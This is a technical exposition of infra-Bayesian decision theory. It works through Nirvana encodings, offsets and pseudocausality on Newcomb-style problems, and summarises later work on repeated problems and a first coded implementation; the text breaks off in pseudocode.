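| Policy | Omega predicted one-boxing | Omega predicted two-boxing | Guarantee without Nirvana | Guarantee with Nirvana |
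|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | 10 | 0, replaced by Nirvana | 0 | 10 |
| Two-box | 11, replaced by Nirvana | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Without Nirvana, the agent takes both boxes because it considers it possible to take one box and find it empty. Nirvana keeps that possibility from lowering the value of one-boxing, so the agent takes one box.

We can divide the payoffs by 11 to fit them between 0 and 1. One-boxing against a correct prediction then earns about 0.91, and two-boxing earns about 0.09. Nirvana doesn't need to be infinite in this problem. If it is worth 1, the top of the range, one-boxing guarantees min(0.91, 1) = 0.91 and two-boxing guarantees min(1, 0.09) = 0.09.

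*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* applies the same idea to an agent that faces the problem repeatedly. The hidden state records Omega's prediction, and each round starts with complete uncertainty about it. One-boxing is the best policy for any number of rounds. A learning agent with this hypothesis in its class must therefore converge to one-boxing to keep its regret low.

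That version has no Nirvana outcome. When the agent contradicts the prediction, the probability of that branch disappears, so the remaining probabilities add up to less than 1. The missing probability is that of a logical contradiction. It adds nothing to the agent's expected loss, which is equivalent to the agent receiving the full reward of 1 in that branch, as it would in Nirvana.

Infinite Nirvana is another reason the 2020 theory uses deterministic policies. If an agent chose between one-boxing and two-boxing with a private coin, it would contradict Omega's prediction half the time, whichever prediction Omega made. Its expected value would be infinite in both environments, so it would prefer tossing the coin to one-boxing, although no real predictor delivers Nirvana. If the coin is part of the environment, a policy specifies what the agent does after each result, and Omega can predict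 that.

### Counterfactual mugging

In counterfactual mugging, Omega tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, Omega asks the agent for 100. If the coin lands tails, Omega gives the agent 10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would have paid on heads. The agent knows the rules, and the coin lands heads.

The agent makes only one decision, so there are again two policies and two environments. Before the toss, their values are as follows:

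| Policy | Omega predicted payment | Omega predicted refusal | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950 | 0 on tails, Nirvana on heads | 4,950 |
| Refuse | 10,000 on tails, Nirvana on heads | 0 | 0 |

Paying is the better plan. After the coin lands heads, though, the agent can only lose money by paying, so it needs a reason to keep to the plan.

The infra-Bayesian update supplies one. It keeps a weight of 0.5 on heads in each environment and moves the value from tails into the offset. The offset is 0.5 × 10,000 = 5,000 if Omega predicted payment and 0 if Omega predicted refusal. Writing *N* for the value of Nirvana, the agent's options are now worth

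pay: min(5,000 − 0.5 × 100, 0 + 0.5*N*) = 4,950

refuse: min(5,000 + 0.5*N*, 0 + 0) = 0

These are the values from before the toss, so the agent pays.

An agent that updates each distribution separately has no offsets. Paying is worth min(−100, *N*) = −100 and refusing is worth min(*N*, 0) = 0, so the agent refuses. Nirvana still rules out the false predictions, but the agent no longer counts the 5,000 that made paying worthwhile.

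The payoffs must again be rescaled to fit the theory's range. Adding 100 to each and dividing by 10,100 turns −100 into 0, 0 into about 0.0099 and 10,000 into 1. If Nirvana is also worth 1, paying earns 0.5 when Omega predicted payment and 0.5 × 0.0099 + 0.5 × 1, or about 0.505, when Omega predicted refusal. Paying therefore guarantees 0.5, while refusing guarantees only about 0.0099. Because the paying agent does only slightly better when the prediction is false, a slightly smaller reward for Nirvana would start to lower the value of paying.

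### XOR blackmail

The two best-known decision theories recommend different actions in Newcomb's problem. Evidential decision theory recommends the action with the highest expected value given that the agent takes it. Since one-boxing is evidence that the opaque box is full, an evidential agent takes one box. Causal decision theory evaluates an action only by what it causes. The choice can't change what is already in the box, and taking both always yields 1 more, so a causal agent takes both.

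In XOR blackmail, the causal agent does better. A house has a 1% chance of a termite infestation that would cost its owner $1,000,000. A blackmailer knows whether there are termites and can predict the owner's response. He sends a letter demanding $1,000 if and only if either there are no termites and the owner will pay, or there are termites and the owner won't pay. The letter explains this rule.

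If the owner's policy is to pay, the letter arrives in the 99% of cases without termites. If the policy is to refuse, it arrives in the 1% of cases with termites.

| Policy | Blackmailer predicted payment | Blackmailer predicted refusal | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.99 × (−1,000) + 0.01 × (−1,000,000) = −10,990 | Nirvana if the letter arrives (1%) | −10,990 |
| Refuse | Nirvana if the letter arrives (99%) | 0.01 × (−1,000,000) = −10,000 | −10,000 |

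Paying doesn't prevent termites. It only adds an average cost of $990, so refusing is the better policy.

After the letter arrives, an evidential agent reasons that if it pays, there are no termites and it loses $1,000, but if it refuses, there are termites and it loses $1,000,000. So it pays. A causal agent refuses because paying can't remove termites.

The infra-Bayesian agent also refuses. If the blackmailer predicted payment, the letter had probability 0.99, and the missed branch contributes 0.01 × (−1,000,000) = −10,000. If he predicted refusal, the letter had probability 0.01, and the missed branch contributes nothing. With these offsets, paying is worth −10,000 − 990 = −10,990 and refusing is worth 0 − 10,000 = −10,000.

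Proper offsets can't be negative, so we should add 1,000,000 to every payoff and divide by 1,000,000 before updating. With Nirvana worth 1, paying then guarantees 0.98901 and refusing guarantees 0.99, so the agent refuses. The shift has to apply to the branch without a letter as well. If we added 1,000,000 only to the payoffs after the letter, paying would be worth −10,000 + 0.99 × 999,000 = 979,010 and refusing 0, and the agent would pay. This error arises because the letter is 99 times as likely if the predictor expects the agent to pay, so the added amount raises the value of paying much more than the value of refusing.

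Counterfactual mugging separates both theories from updateless decision theory, which follows the policy that looked best before any observation. A causal agent refuses to pay because paying brings about nothing good, and an evidential agent refuses because it already knows the coin landed heads.

| Problem | Causal | Evidential | Updateless | Infra-Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Two-box | One-box | One-box | One-box |
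| XOR blackmail | Refuse | Pay | Refuse | Refuse |
| Counterfactual mugging | Refuse | Refuse | Pay | Pay |

The last two columns agree because, in each of these problems, *V*(π) is the true value of the policy and the update preserves the ranking of policies.

On AXRP (2021), Kosoy said that infra-Bayesianism basically solves Newcomb's problem, counterfactual mugging and the other paradoxes of this kind. In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), she described its behaviour as more or less equivalent to functional decision theory, a close relative of updateless decision theory. Under functional decision theory, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of every copy of its decision procedure, including the one a predictor runs. The three verdicts support her 2022 description, but her 2021 claim is too strong because the construction doesn't work for every predictor.

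A reader of the 2020 introduction suspected that infra-Bayesianism resembles functional decision theory only in behaviour. He thought that an infra-Bayesian agent asks which actions look good across a probability distribution, when it should ask what logically causes a program to succeed. Kosoy saw some truth in this, because the agent's beliefs must take a form it can learn, and it does not start with a finished system of logical relationships. She added that the hypotheses still reflect the structure of each problem, so an agent that uses them should need much less experience than one that treats the predictor as a black box and learns by trial and error.

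### Whether Nirvana is evidential reasoning in disguise

Another reader, responding to a short introduction to the theory, argued that its treatment of Newcomb's problem contains nothing new. An evidential agent that gives no credence to worlds where Omega is wrong also compares 10 with 1 and takes one box. The reader suspected that Nirvana is only a disguised way of giving those worlds no credence.

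The introduction's author accepted the point for Newcomb's problem but responded with the example of counterfactual mugging. In that problem, an evidential agent refuses to pay because it ignores the branch the coin flip ruled out, while the infra-Bayesian agent pays.

This answer is correct, but the difference comes from the offsets, not from Nirvana. Suppose an agent uses the Nirvana construction and updates each distribution separately. It one-boxes in Newcomb's problem, where there is nothing to update on. It refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging, as we saw. In XOR blackmail, once the letter arrives, paying is worth min(−1,000, *N*) = −1,000 and refusing is worth min(*N*, −1,000,000) = −1,000,000, so the agent pays. Evidential decision theory gives the same answers in all three problems. So the reader was right about the encoding of predictors but not about the theory as a whole.

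An evidential agent could also make the same choices as an infra-Bayesian agent by choosing a whole policy at the start. It expects to lose $10,000 given a policy of refusing the blackmailer, and $10,990 given a policy of paying. With a perfect predictor, the two approaches then differ only in how they represent the agent's uncertainty about its own choice. An evidential agent must assign each policy a probability before conditioning on it, whereas the infra-Bayesian set includes an environment for every policy without assigning them probabilities.

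### Whether Nirvana depends on worst-case choice

Rohin Shah, who had doubted that anything forces worst-case reasoning, asked whether the opposite convention would work just as well, with the agent judging each policy by its best case and receiving a reward of minus infinity whenever a prediction turns out false. Kosoy confirmed that this agent would behave the same way in Newcomb's problem.

In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing is then worth max(10, −∞) = 10 and two-boxing is worth max(−∞, 1) = 1. In counterfactual mugging, paying is worth 4,950 and refusing is worth 0, as before. The infinite penalty keeps false predictions from setting the maximum, just as Nirvana keeps them from setting the minimum.

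The infinite penalty and best-case choice have to be used together. Appel at first thought Shah wanted to combine the penalty with worst-case choice, and warned against it. Every policy contradicts some possible prediction, so every policy would be worth minus infinity and the agent would have no reason to prefer any of them.

Averaging over the predictions doesn't work either. With infinite Nirvana, every policy in these problems would have infinite value. With a finite Nirvana, false predictions would still contribute to the average. Suppose Nirvana is worth 10,000 in counterfactual mugging and the agent considers the two predictions equally likely. Paying earns 4,950 if Omega predicted payment and 5,000 if Omega predicted refusal, an average of 4,975. Refusing earns 10,000 if Omega predicted payment and 0 if Omega predicted refusal, an average of 5,000. The agent therefore refuses, because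 it counts the Nirvana reward it would get if Omega had wrongly predicted payment.

Shah's example therefore shows that these verdicts don't support worst-case choice over best-case choice. Kosoy instead argues for maximin because of the guarantees it provides. An agent that already uses maximin for that reason needs false predictions to lead to a very good outcome, not a very bad one.

### Nirvana as the value of a contradiction

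Appel later concluded that Nirvana follows from the mathematics once the theory is in its simplest form. He used to see it as a hack that happened to work, and in the construction above it does look like a trick added to get the right answers.

His derivation starts from a belief about complete histories, including the agent's own actions. For Newcomb's problem, the belief set contains two possibilities. In one, Omega predicts one-boxing, and the agent takes one box and receives 10. In the other, Omega predicts two-boxing, and the agent takes both boxes and receives 1. Omega's prediction is correct in both, and neither involves Nirvana.

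To find the value of a policy, the agent updates this belief on the event that the history is one the policy could produce. The update needs an off-event value *g*. When the agent updates on an observation, dynamic consistency requires *g* to be the reward it would have earned on the other branches. Appel argues that *g* can be a constant when the agent updates on its own policy, because once it has decided what to do, it has no reason to care what it would have earned by deciding otherwise.

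The choice is between *g* = 0, which tends to give the most influence to distributions that made the agent's action unlikely, and *g* = 1, which tends to give the most to those that made it likely, as with any other event. An agent that wants to know what will happen if it acts should rely on the distribution under which it probably acts, which favours *g* = 1.

In Newcomb's problem with payoffs divided by 11, updating on one-boxing with *g* = 1 leaves the first possibility unchanged and turns the second into an offset of 1, so one-boxing is worth min(10/11, 1) = 10/11. Updating on two-boxing does the reverse and gives min(1, 1/11) = 1/11. The Nirvana construction gives the same values, but this update doesn't need an added reward for false predictions.

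The value of 1 can also be interpreted as the value of a contradiction. If the agent learns facts that no member of its belief set allows, the set becomes empty, and its lower expectation is the greatest lower bound of an empty collection of numbers. Every number is a lower bound for an empty collection, so the lower expectation is infinite, or 1 if values can't exceed 1. An impossible situation therefore automatically gets the highest possible value, and Nirvana is a name for that value when we treat the contradiction as an ordinary outcome.

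The derivation makes Nirvana less arbitrary, but it still depends on using the worst case, which was already part of the theory. It also depends on treating the agent's own policy differently from its observations, which requires Appel's argument about what an agent should care about once it has decided.

### The cosmic ray problem

Appel applied the same update to a problem that has no predictor but still troubles evidential decision theory. An agent can go left, which is worth 0.4, or right, which is worth 0.5. There is a small chance that a cosmic ray hits the agent, flips its choice and corrupts its later decisions, which makes the result worth 0. The agent is 99.9% sure that it will go left, and believes that if it goes right, a cosmic ray will almost certainly be the cause.

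An evidential agent sees going right as evidence of a cosmic ray, so it goes left. Going left confirms its belief that it goes left, no matter how poor the choice is. A causal agent that regards the rays as independent of its decision compares 0.5 with 0.4 and goes right.

What the infra-Bayesian agent does depends on how we write its belief. Appel compared three versions, each with *g* = 1 for the action the agent doesn't take:

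| Belief set | Value of left | Value of right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One distribution: left with probability 0.999, right because of a ray with probability 0.001 | 0.4006 | 0.999 | Right |
| Two distributions: certainly left, or certainly right because of a ray | 0.4 | 0 | Left |
| Two distributions: the agent intends left or intends right, and a ray flips the choice with probability 0.001 | 0.4006 | 0.5005 | Right |

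In the first version, going right is worth 0.001 × 0 + 0.999 × 1 = 0.999. Almost all of this value comes from contradicting the belief that the agent will go left. The agent avoids the evidential trap, but the same calculation could be disastrous elsewhere. For example, it would lead an agent that was nearly certain it would never launch nuclear weapons to launch them.

Earlier proposals in decision theory have a milder form of this behaviour. In modal decision theory, for example, an agent takes any action it proves it won't take, which stops it from rejecting an option because of a self-fulfilling proof. With the infra-Bayesian update, the incentive appears even when an action is only improbable under every distribution in the set.

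The second version represents a world in which going right causes the cosmic ray, so left is the correct choice. The third represents a free choice with a small risk of interference. If the agent intended to go right, going right is worth 0.999 × 0.5 + 0.001 × 1 = 0.5005. This is the minimum because the other distribution gives 0.999. The agent goes right, which is the correct choice here.

Separate updating would fail in this third version. Each distribution gives the unintended action a probability of only 0.001, and only a ray can cause it. Conditioning therefore gives both left and right a worst case of 0, so the agent is indifferent between them. The update with *g* = 1 avoids this because it gives little weight to a distribution under which the action was unlikely.

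Appel concludes that an agent should have Knightian uncertainty about its own choice. For every action the agent might take, its belief set needs a member under which the agent probably takes that action, so that this member can determine the action's value. The Nirvana construction meets this condition by including one environment for each policy.

A prior over several hypotheses gives some protection when one of them breaks the rule. Suppose that under a hypothesis with weight 0.1, the agent certainly won't launch the weapons, while under one with weight 0.9, a launch is possible and has value 0. If contradictions have value 1, launching is worth 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1, so the agent prefers any alternative that guarantees more than 0.1.

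## Checking whether a predictor problem can be encoded

The Nirvana construction gives a policy its true value only if no false prediction sets the minimum. Appel's informal test for this is whether the agent, if the predictor were wrong about it, would have a good chance of reaching the situation in which it could disprove the prediction.

In Newcomb's problem, if Omega expects two-boxing and the agent takes one box, the agent contradicts the prediction as soon as it chooses. Other predictors act on a false prediction by keeping the agent out of the situation the prediction was about, so the agent has no chance to contradict it.

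| Problem | Agent's policy | False prediction | Chance of exposing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | One-box | Two-box | 1 |
| XOR blackmail | Refuse | Pay | 0.99 |
| Counterfactual mugging | Pay | Refuse | 0.5 |
| Parfit's hitchhiker, driver right 99% of the time | Pay | Refuse | 0.01 |
| Transparent Newcomb, perfect predictor | One-box if the box is full | Two-box if the box is full | 0 |

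### Parfit's hitchhiker

An agent is dying in the desert. A driver will take it to the city only if he predicts that it will pay him once it gets there. In Appel's version, the driver's predictions are right 99% of the time. Being alive and poorer is worth 0.4, being alive and richer is worth 0.5, and death is worth 0.

A belief function can describe this directly, by giving the outcomes of each policy:

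pay: 0.99 × 0.4 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.396

refuse: 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.005

Updating on having reached the city changes neither number, because the branch in which the agent dies adds 0 to the offset. The agent pays because an agent that refuses would probably not have reached the city, and not reaching it is the worst possible outcome.

The Nirvana construction replaces this description with two environments. If the driver predicted payment, he rescues the agent with probability 0.99. If he predicted refusal, he rescues it with probability 0.01. Writing *N* for the value of Nirvana, the policies are worth:

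| Policy | Driver predicted payment | Driver predicted refusal | Guarantee, *N* = 100 | Guarantee, *N* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.396 | 0.01*N* | 0.396 | 0.01 |
| Refuse | 0.99*N* | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

With *N* = 100 the guarantees equal the true values. With *N* = 1 the agent still pays, but only because 0.01 is more than 0.005. It expects to die in the desert whatever it does, and pays for the sake of a 1% chance of Nirvana. The guarantee for paying equals its true value only if 0.01*N* is at least 0.396, so Nirvana must be worth at least 39.6.

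Appel warned that a small change to such a problem can make the agent choose wrongly. Suppose the agent can also set off on foot before the driver arrives, which is worth 0.05. Walking contradicts either prediction about what the agent would do in the city, since both assume that it waits for the car. With *N* = 1, false predictions therefore leave the value of walking at 0.05, while waiting and paying is still valued at only 0.01. The agent walks, although waiting and paying would actually earn 0.396.

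If the driver is never wrong, even an infinite Nirvana doesn't help. The environment with a prediction of refusal gave no probability to reaching the city, so once the agent is there, the ordinary update sets that environment's weight to 0. Its offset is also 0 because the agent would have died. It is therefore worth 0 whether the agent pays or refuses, so both policies guarantee 0. A reader who tried to work through this case mistakenly thought that the environment would become impossible once the agent was in the city and so count as Nirvana. The direct description still gives the right answer, with paying worth 0.4 and refusing worth 0.

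### Transparent Newcomb

In transparent Newcomb, the agent can see into both boxes before it chooses. One always holds $1,000. The other holds $1,000,000 if Omega predicted that the agent would take only that box on seeing it full, and is otherwise empty. Omega is never wrong. A policy now specifies what the agent does if that box is full and what it does if it is empty, so there are four policies. In the table, payoffs are fractions of $1,001,000, the most the boxes could hold, and Nirvana has a payoff of 1.

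| If empty | If full | True value | Omega predicted one-boxing on full | Omega predicted one-boxing on empty, two-boxing on full | Omega predicted two-boxing on both | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | One-box | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| One-box | Two-box | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Two-box | One-box | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Two-box | Two-box | 0.001 | 1 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

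The encoded agent takes both boxes if the large one is empty and has no preference about what to do if it is full. Only the choice when it is full matters, because the agent earns the $1,000,000 by one-boxing then. If Omega wrongly expects two-boxing, it leaves the large box empty, and the agent never faces a full one. Raising the value of Nirvana changes nothing, because the agent has no chance of reaching it in the environment that sets the minimum.

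The problem becomes easy if Omega instead predicts the other half of the policy, which is what the agent does when the large box is empty. Suppose Omega leaves the large box empty if and only if it predicts that the agent would take both boxes on seeing it empty. The best policy is then to take one box if the large one is empty and both if it is full, which earns $1,001,000. If Omega wrongly expects this agent to take both boxes on seeing the large one empty, it leaves that box empty, and the agent falsifies the prediction by taking only one. The encoding therefore selects the right policy. Whether an encoding works depends on whether the predictor's response to a false prediction makes the agent face the choice that was wrongly predicted, not on transparency as such.

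### Causal, pseudocausal and acausal beliefs

Kosoy and Appel classify belief functions by how the agent's policy can affect what happens.

A causal belief function comes from running every policy in the same set of environments, each with its own scale and offset. These environments respond only to the agent's actions. As noted earlier, the outcomes of Newcomb's problem have this form.

Pseudocausal belief functions also allow some dependence on the policy. With infinite Nirvana, the condition is that if an a-measure in Θ(π) gives weight only to histories that π′ could also have produced, then it is also in Θ(π′). This means outcomes can't depend on what the agent would do in situations of probability zero. Counterfactual mugging and XOR blackmail are pseudocausal but not causal.

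An acausal belief function may depend on the policy in any way that satisfies the general conditions on belief functions. Transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor requires this freedom. An agent that always two-boxes finds the large box empty and takes both boxes. An agent that one-boxes only when the large box is full could have produced the same history, since it also takes both boxes when the large one is empty. Pseudocausality would therefore add this history to the second agent's belief set, even though a perfect predictor would have filled the box for that agent.

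If Nirvana is worth 1, pseudocausality is a stricter requirement. Let *C*(π′) be 1 on histories that π′ could produce and 0 elsewhere. For every reward function *U* between 0 and 1, and all policies π and π′, the condition is

E_Θ(π)[*C*(π′)*U* + 1 − *C*(π′)] ≥ E_Θ(π′)[*U*]

The left side is what an agent with policy π′ gets when the predictor predicted π, with every contradiction worth 1. The right side is what it gets when the prediction is correct. The condition requires that a misprediction never leave the agent worse off than a correct prediction. In Parfit's hitchhiker, a paying agent gets 0.01 on the left and 0.396 on the right, so the problem fails this version of the condition but passes the infinite one.

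The classes matter because algorithms are easier to design for a process that unfolds step by step from a hidden state. Appel proved that every well-behaved process like this, even one that allows contradictions, produces a pseudocausal belief function (up to normalisation). To get an acausal belief function, the agent must also update the starting state on its whole policy.

| Translation | Method | Loss |
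|---|---|---|
| Pseudocausal to causal | Turn every contradiction into a Nirvana outcome | None |
| Causal to pseudocausal | Remove the a-measures that give Nirvana any chance | No guarantee changes, but the belief may no longer come from a set of environments |
| Acausal to pseudocausal | Allow the predictor to be wrong in every possible way | Guarantees may fall |

In the last of these translations, the new value of π′ is the minimum of the left side of the formula over all predictions π. These include the correct prediction, so the translation can lower the value but cannot raise it. In the hitchhiker problem, the value falls from 0.396 to 0.01.

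Appel also worked out when this translation is safe. In his example, an agent has died in Egypt, and the god Anubis decides whether to admit it to the afterlife. Anubis judges the agent by what it would do in some very unlikely situation there. If he is wrong, a monster eats the agent, which has almost no chance to prove him wrong. Such a problem is harmless if predictions about unlikely situations have only small effects, or if the agent's ordinary rewards are small compared with Nirvana.

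A single number *x* between 0 and 1 covers both. For beliefs made of probability distributions, a problem is *x*-pseudocausal if, for every distribution μ in Θ(π) and every policy π′,

μ(histories π′ could not produce) ≥ *x* · (distance from μ to the nearest distribution in Θ(π′))

The left side is the chance of exposing the false prediction. The distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event, so it measures how much the false prediction changes what happens. If the condition holds, all ordinary rewards lie between 0 and *x*, and Nirvana is still worth 1, then the translation leaves every guarantee unchanged.

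For a paying hitchhiker whom the driver expects to refuse, the chance of exposure is 0.01 and the distance is 0.99, so *x* can be at most 1/99. Shrinking the rewards by a factor of 99 has the same effect as multiplying Nirvana's value by 99. Appel's *N* = 100 is therefore enough for any rewards between 0 and 1, while the rewards he used need only 39.6. *x* is 1 for Newcomb's problem and 1/2 for counterfactual mugging. Counterfactual mugging still works with Nirvana worth 1 because the condition covers every reward function, including ones much less favourable than the usual payoffs.

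No positive *x* works for perfect transparent Newcomb. One option is to keep the direct description and give up the set of environments. Another is to use surmeasures, an extended kind of measure from the 2020 theory that marks some Nirvana histories as possible even though their probability is zero. An infinite reward then still counts, so taking the minimum rules it out. With surmeasures, every acausal belief function has an equivalent form in terms of environments.

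A different repair adds random exploration. A coin occasionally makes the agent do the opposite of what it intends, and Omega, which knows the coin's result, then reverses its decision about whether to fill the box. Suppose Omega wrongly thinks that the agent intends to two-box on a full box. When the coin triggers exploration, Omega expects one-boxing and fills the box. The agent sees a full box and intends to take only that one, which shows that Omega's prediction about its intention was false. The drawback is that the agent occasionally takes the wrong action.

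### How much Nirvana should be worth

An infinite Nirvana needs only a nonzero chance of exposure, so it covers more problems than a finite one. Kosoy and Appel used it for this reason in their 2020 account of decision theory, although they already considered a finite Nirvana mathematically cleaner.

Nirvana's infinite value complicates the mathematics throughout. Signed measures can't put negative weight on Nirvana, because the agent's value could then be minus infinity. Before an update, the agent must remove a-measures that give Nirvana a chance on branches that did not occur, or the offset would become infinite. To combine causal hypotheses into a prior, the agent has to remove Nirvana, mix the hypotheses and then add Nirvana back.

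With an infinite Nirvana reward, expected value can also jump when a predictor's error rate reaches zero. Suppose an agent in transparent Newcomb one-boxes only when it sees a full box, and Omega has a small probability of wrongly predicting that it will always two-box. The agent's expected value is infinite at every positive error rate, because it has some chance of seeing a full box and reaching Nirvana, but drops to $1,000 when the error rate is zero. Appel later attributed much of the complexity of the 2020 definitions to trying to combine an infinite Nirvana with rewards between 0 and 1.

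The difference matters more when the prior covers several hypotheses. In the earlier nuclear weapons example, launching was worth only 0.1 when Nirvana was worth 1. If Nirvana is worth infinity, launching has infinite value, and the 90% of the prior that counts against it no longer matters.

Randomised policies show a similar contrast. The private coin that an infinite Nirvana makes irresistible in Newcomb's problem is still slightly tempting with a top-reward Nirvana. With the payoffs of 10 and 1 from the previous section, divided by 11, an agent that two-boxes with probability 1/11 gets

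(10/11) × (10/11) + (1/11) × 1 = 111/121 if Omega predicted one-boxing

(10/11) × 1 + (1/11) × (1/11) = 111/121 if Omega predicted two-boxing

This is about 0.917, slightly more than the 0.909 from always taking one box. The error is small, but restricting the agent to deterministic policies is still useful with a finite Nirvana.

A finite Nirvana also fits learning theory better, because regret bounds assume bounded rewards. The agent can treat Nirvana as the highest reward at every later step and discount it like any other reward. It must then have a reasonably large chance of exposing a false prediction reasonably soon. In 2021 Appel listed as an open problem how quickly such an agent approaches the right behaviour as it discounts the future less and less. He was particularly concerned about predictors whose mistakes lie ever further in the future.

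### Repeated problems

In December 2025, Gelb gave a version of the encoding for agents that face the same problem repeatedly. In this version, already mentioned for Newcomb's problem, the missing probability of a contradiction replaces Nirvana.

A contribution assigns a non-negative weight to each outcome, with a total of at most 1. In terms of rewards, a contribution θ gives a reward function *f* the value

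E_θ[*f*] + 1 − (total weight of θ)

so it is an a-measure whose scale and offset add up to 1. A supracontribution is a closed, convex set of contributions that includes the zero contribution and everything one can get from a member by lowering its weights. Lowering a weight moves probability from an ordinary outcome to a contradiction, which is worth 1, so these additions never reduce the guarantee. Gelb calls such sets fuzzy because a distribution can belong to one partially. Its degree of membership is the largest *p* for which the set contains the distribution with all its weights multiplied by *p*.

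One reader noted that contributions match the weighted probability measures that Joe Halpern studied. Halpern and Leung used those measures to minimise weighted regret, whereas the infra-Bayesian rule maximises a weighted guarantee. Someone replying under Gelb's post argues that minimising weighted regret works poorly with learning.

A semi-environment is like an environment, except that its probabilities for the next observation may add up to less than 1. A fuzzy supra-POMDP uses hidden states to describe a set of semi-environments. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is one whose state the agent sees only in part.) A fuzzy supra-POMDP consists of states, actions, observations, a supracontribution for the starting state, a rule that determines what the agent observes in each state, and a transition rule that gives a supracontribution over next states for each state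 and action.

Gelb defines a Newcombian problem as a function ν that takes the agent's policy and the observations so far and returns a distribution over the next observation, together with a reward for each complete episode. Every episode lasts *H* steps. To encode the problem, she makes each state a pair of a predicted policy and the observations so far. The process starts with complete uncertainty about the prediction and then follows three rules:

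- If the agent's action matches the predicted policy, ν determines the next observation.
- If the action contradicts the predicted policy, the transition gives the zero contribution and all the probability on that branch disappears.
- At the end of an episode, the process starts again with a new, completely uncertain prediction.

If a branch disappears in a late episode, the whole run disappears with it, including any poor results from earlier episodes. A contradiction is therefore worth the full reward for the entire run, so small chances of exposure can accumulate.

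Gelb's definition of pseudocausality depends on the problem's rewards. ν is pseudocausal if it has an optimal policy π* such that any policy π whose possible outcomes are all compatible with π* is also optimal. An outcome is compatible with π* if π* would have taken the same actions after the same observations.

Transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor fails the check. An optimal policy one-boxes when the box is full and may one-box or two-box when it is empty. If we change that policy to two-box when the box is full, the agent only ever sees an empty box. It then acts exactly as the optimal policy would, but earns at most $1,000. Parfit's hitchhiker with a perfect driver also fails, because an agent that would refuse to pay always dies in the desert, and that outcome is consistent with a policy of paying. With a 99% accurate driver, the refusing agent sometimes reaches the city and refuses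 to pay, which is inconsistent with a policy of paying, so the problem passes.

Let *V*_ν(π) be the true expected reward of a policy over infinitely many episodes and *V*_M(π) its guarantee in the encoded problem. Both are discounted by a factor γ per episode and scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Translated from losses, Gelb's theorem says that if ν is pseudocausal, then

lim as γ → 1 of | max over π of *V*_M(π) − max over π of *V*_ν(π) | = 0

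Furthermore, suppose we choose a policy π_γ for each γ. If the guarantee *V*_M(π_γ) approaches the maximum of *V*_M as γ → 1, then the true value *V*_ν(π_γ) also approaches the maximum of *V*_ν.

The minimum covers the case where the predictor is right in every episode, so *V*_M(π) is never above *V*_ν(π). The rest of the proof has to show that the best guarantee isn't much lower than the best true value.

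Suppose the agent follows π* in every episode. If a false prediction destroys no probability, the outcomes are those of some policy whose possible outcomes are all compatible with π*. By pseudocausality that policy is optimal, so the false prediction does no harm. Every harmful prediction therefore destroys some probability. Only finitely many cases need checking, so for some α below 1, at most a fraction α of the probability survives each harmful prediction.

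Let *v** be the best true value of a single episode, and suppose there are *m* harmful predictions. At most α^*m* of the probability remains and the rest is worth 1, so the agent's value is at least 1 − α^*m*. The value is also at least γ^*m* · *v**, since the harm is greatest when all *m* come at the start. The first bound is close to 1 when *m* is large, and the second is close to *v** when *m* is small and γ is close to 1. For example, with α = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999, the value is above 0.99 if there are 500 or more harmful predictions, and at most 0.5% below *v** if there are fewer.

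The second half of the theorem follows because a policy's true value lies between its guarantee and the best true value. If the guarantee is close to the best true value, the policy's true value must be too.

We can see the effect in two problems that go badly when the agent faces them once. They are the hitchhiker with a 99% accurate driver, and transparent Newcomb with an Omega that fills the box 1% of the time even when it predicts that the agent would two-box on seeing it full. The table gives the guaranteed average reward per episode, with all episodes weighted equally.

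| Episodes | Hitchhiker: always pay | Transparent Newcomb: one-box only if the box is full |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.011 |
| 10 | 0.096 | 0.097 |
| 100 | 0.396 | 0.634 |
| 1,000 | 0.396 | 0.963 |
| 10,000 | 0.396 | 0.996 |
| True value | 0.396 | 0.999 |

In a single episode of this transparent Newcomb problem, always two-boxing is also worth 0.011, because taking both boxes when the large one is full earns the top payoff. The guaranteed value of two-boxing stays at 0.011 no matter how many episodes there are, so when the problem repeats, the agent prefers to take only the large box when it is full.

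The theorem gives no general rate, and it doesn't help an agent that meets such a predictor only once. It also relies on a contradiction wiping out the record of the whole run, which is a stronger reward than Nirvana from the contradiction onwards.

### What the agent's policy brings about

Gelb describes infra-Bayesian decision theory as an approximation to functional decision theory, which recommends the best policy in all of her examples, including perfect transparent Newcomb. She sees an advantage in the infra-Bayesian version because it is defined precisely enough to run as code in a learning agent.

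The failure on transparent Newcomb supports part of the earlier suspicion that infra-Bayesian agents don't account for the logical consequences of their own program. An agent whose program one-boxes on a full box makes a perfect Omega fill the box. The encoded hypothesis leaves out this connection. It requires only that Omega's prediction not contradict anything the agent actually does, and an empty box satisfies that requirement.

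The objection applies to the encoding, not to maximin or belief functions in general. A direct description of the problem gives each policy its own belief set, and the set for a policy that one-boxes on a full box contains only the outcome with $1,000,000. An agent with these beliefs chooses correctly. But someone has to supply the beliefs or give the agent a way to learn them, and Kosoy restricted the agent's hypotheses because they should be learnable. An agent that would two-box on a full box always finds the box empty, as it would if the box were empty regardless of its policy. It could discover the difference only by changing what it would do with a full box, and the encoded hypothesis gives it no reason to do so.

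## Programming the update and testing it

In May 2026, nearly six years after the 2020 posts, Aryal and colleagues published the first attempt to run the infra-Bayesian update inside a learning agent. They call it a proof of concept, and their code is public. It covers problems with finitely many outcomes and no states, so the agent faces the same choice every round and its actions don't change what comes next.

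### The agent's loop

The agent stores its belief as a list of a-measures, the corners of its set. It also has a list of candidate policies, which may be randomised. In the loop below, *f* is the reward function over complete histories.

```
belief = corners of the starting set
each round:
    for each candidate policy π:
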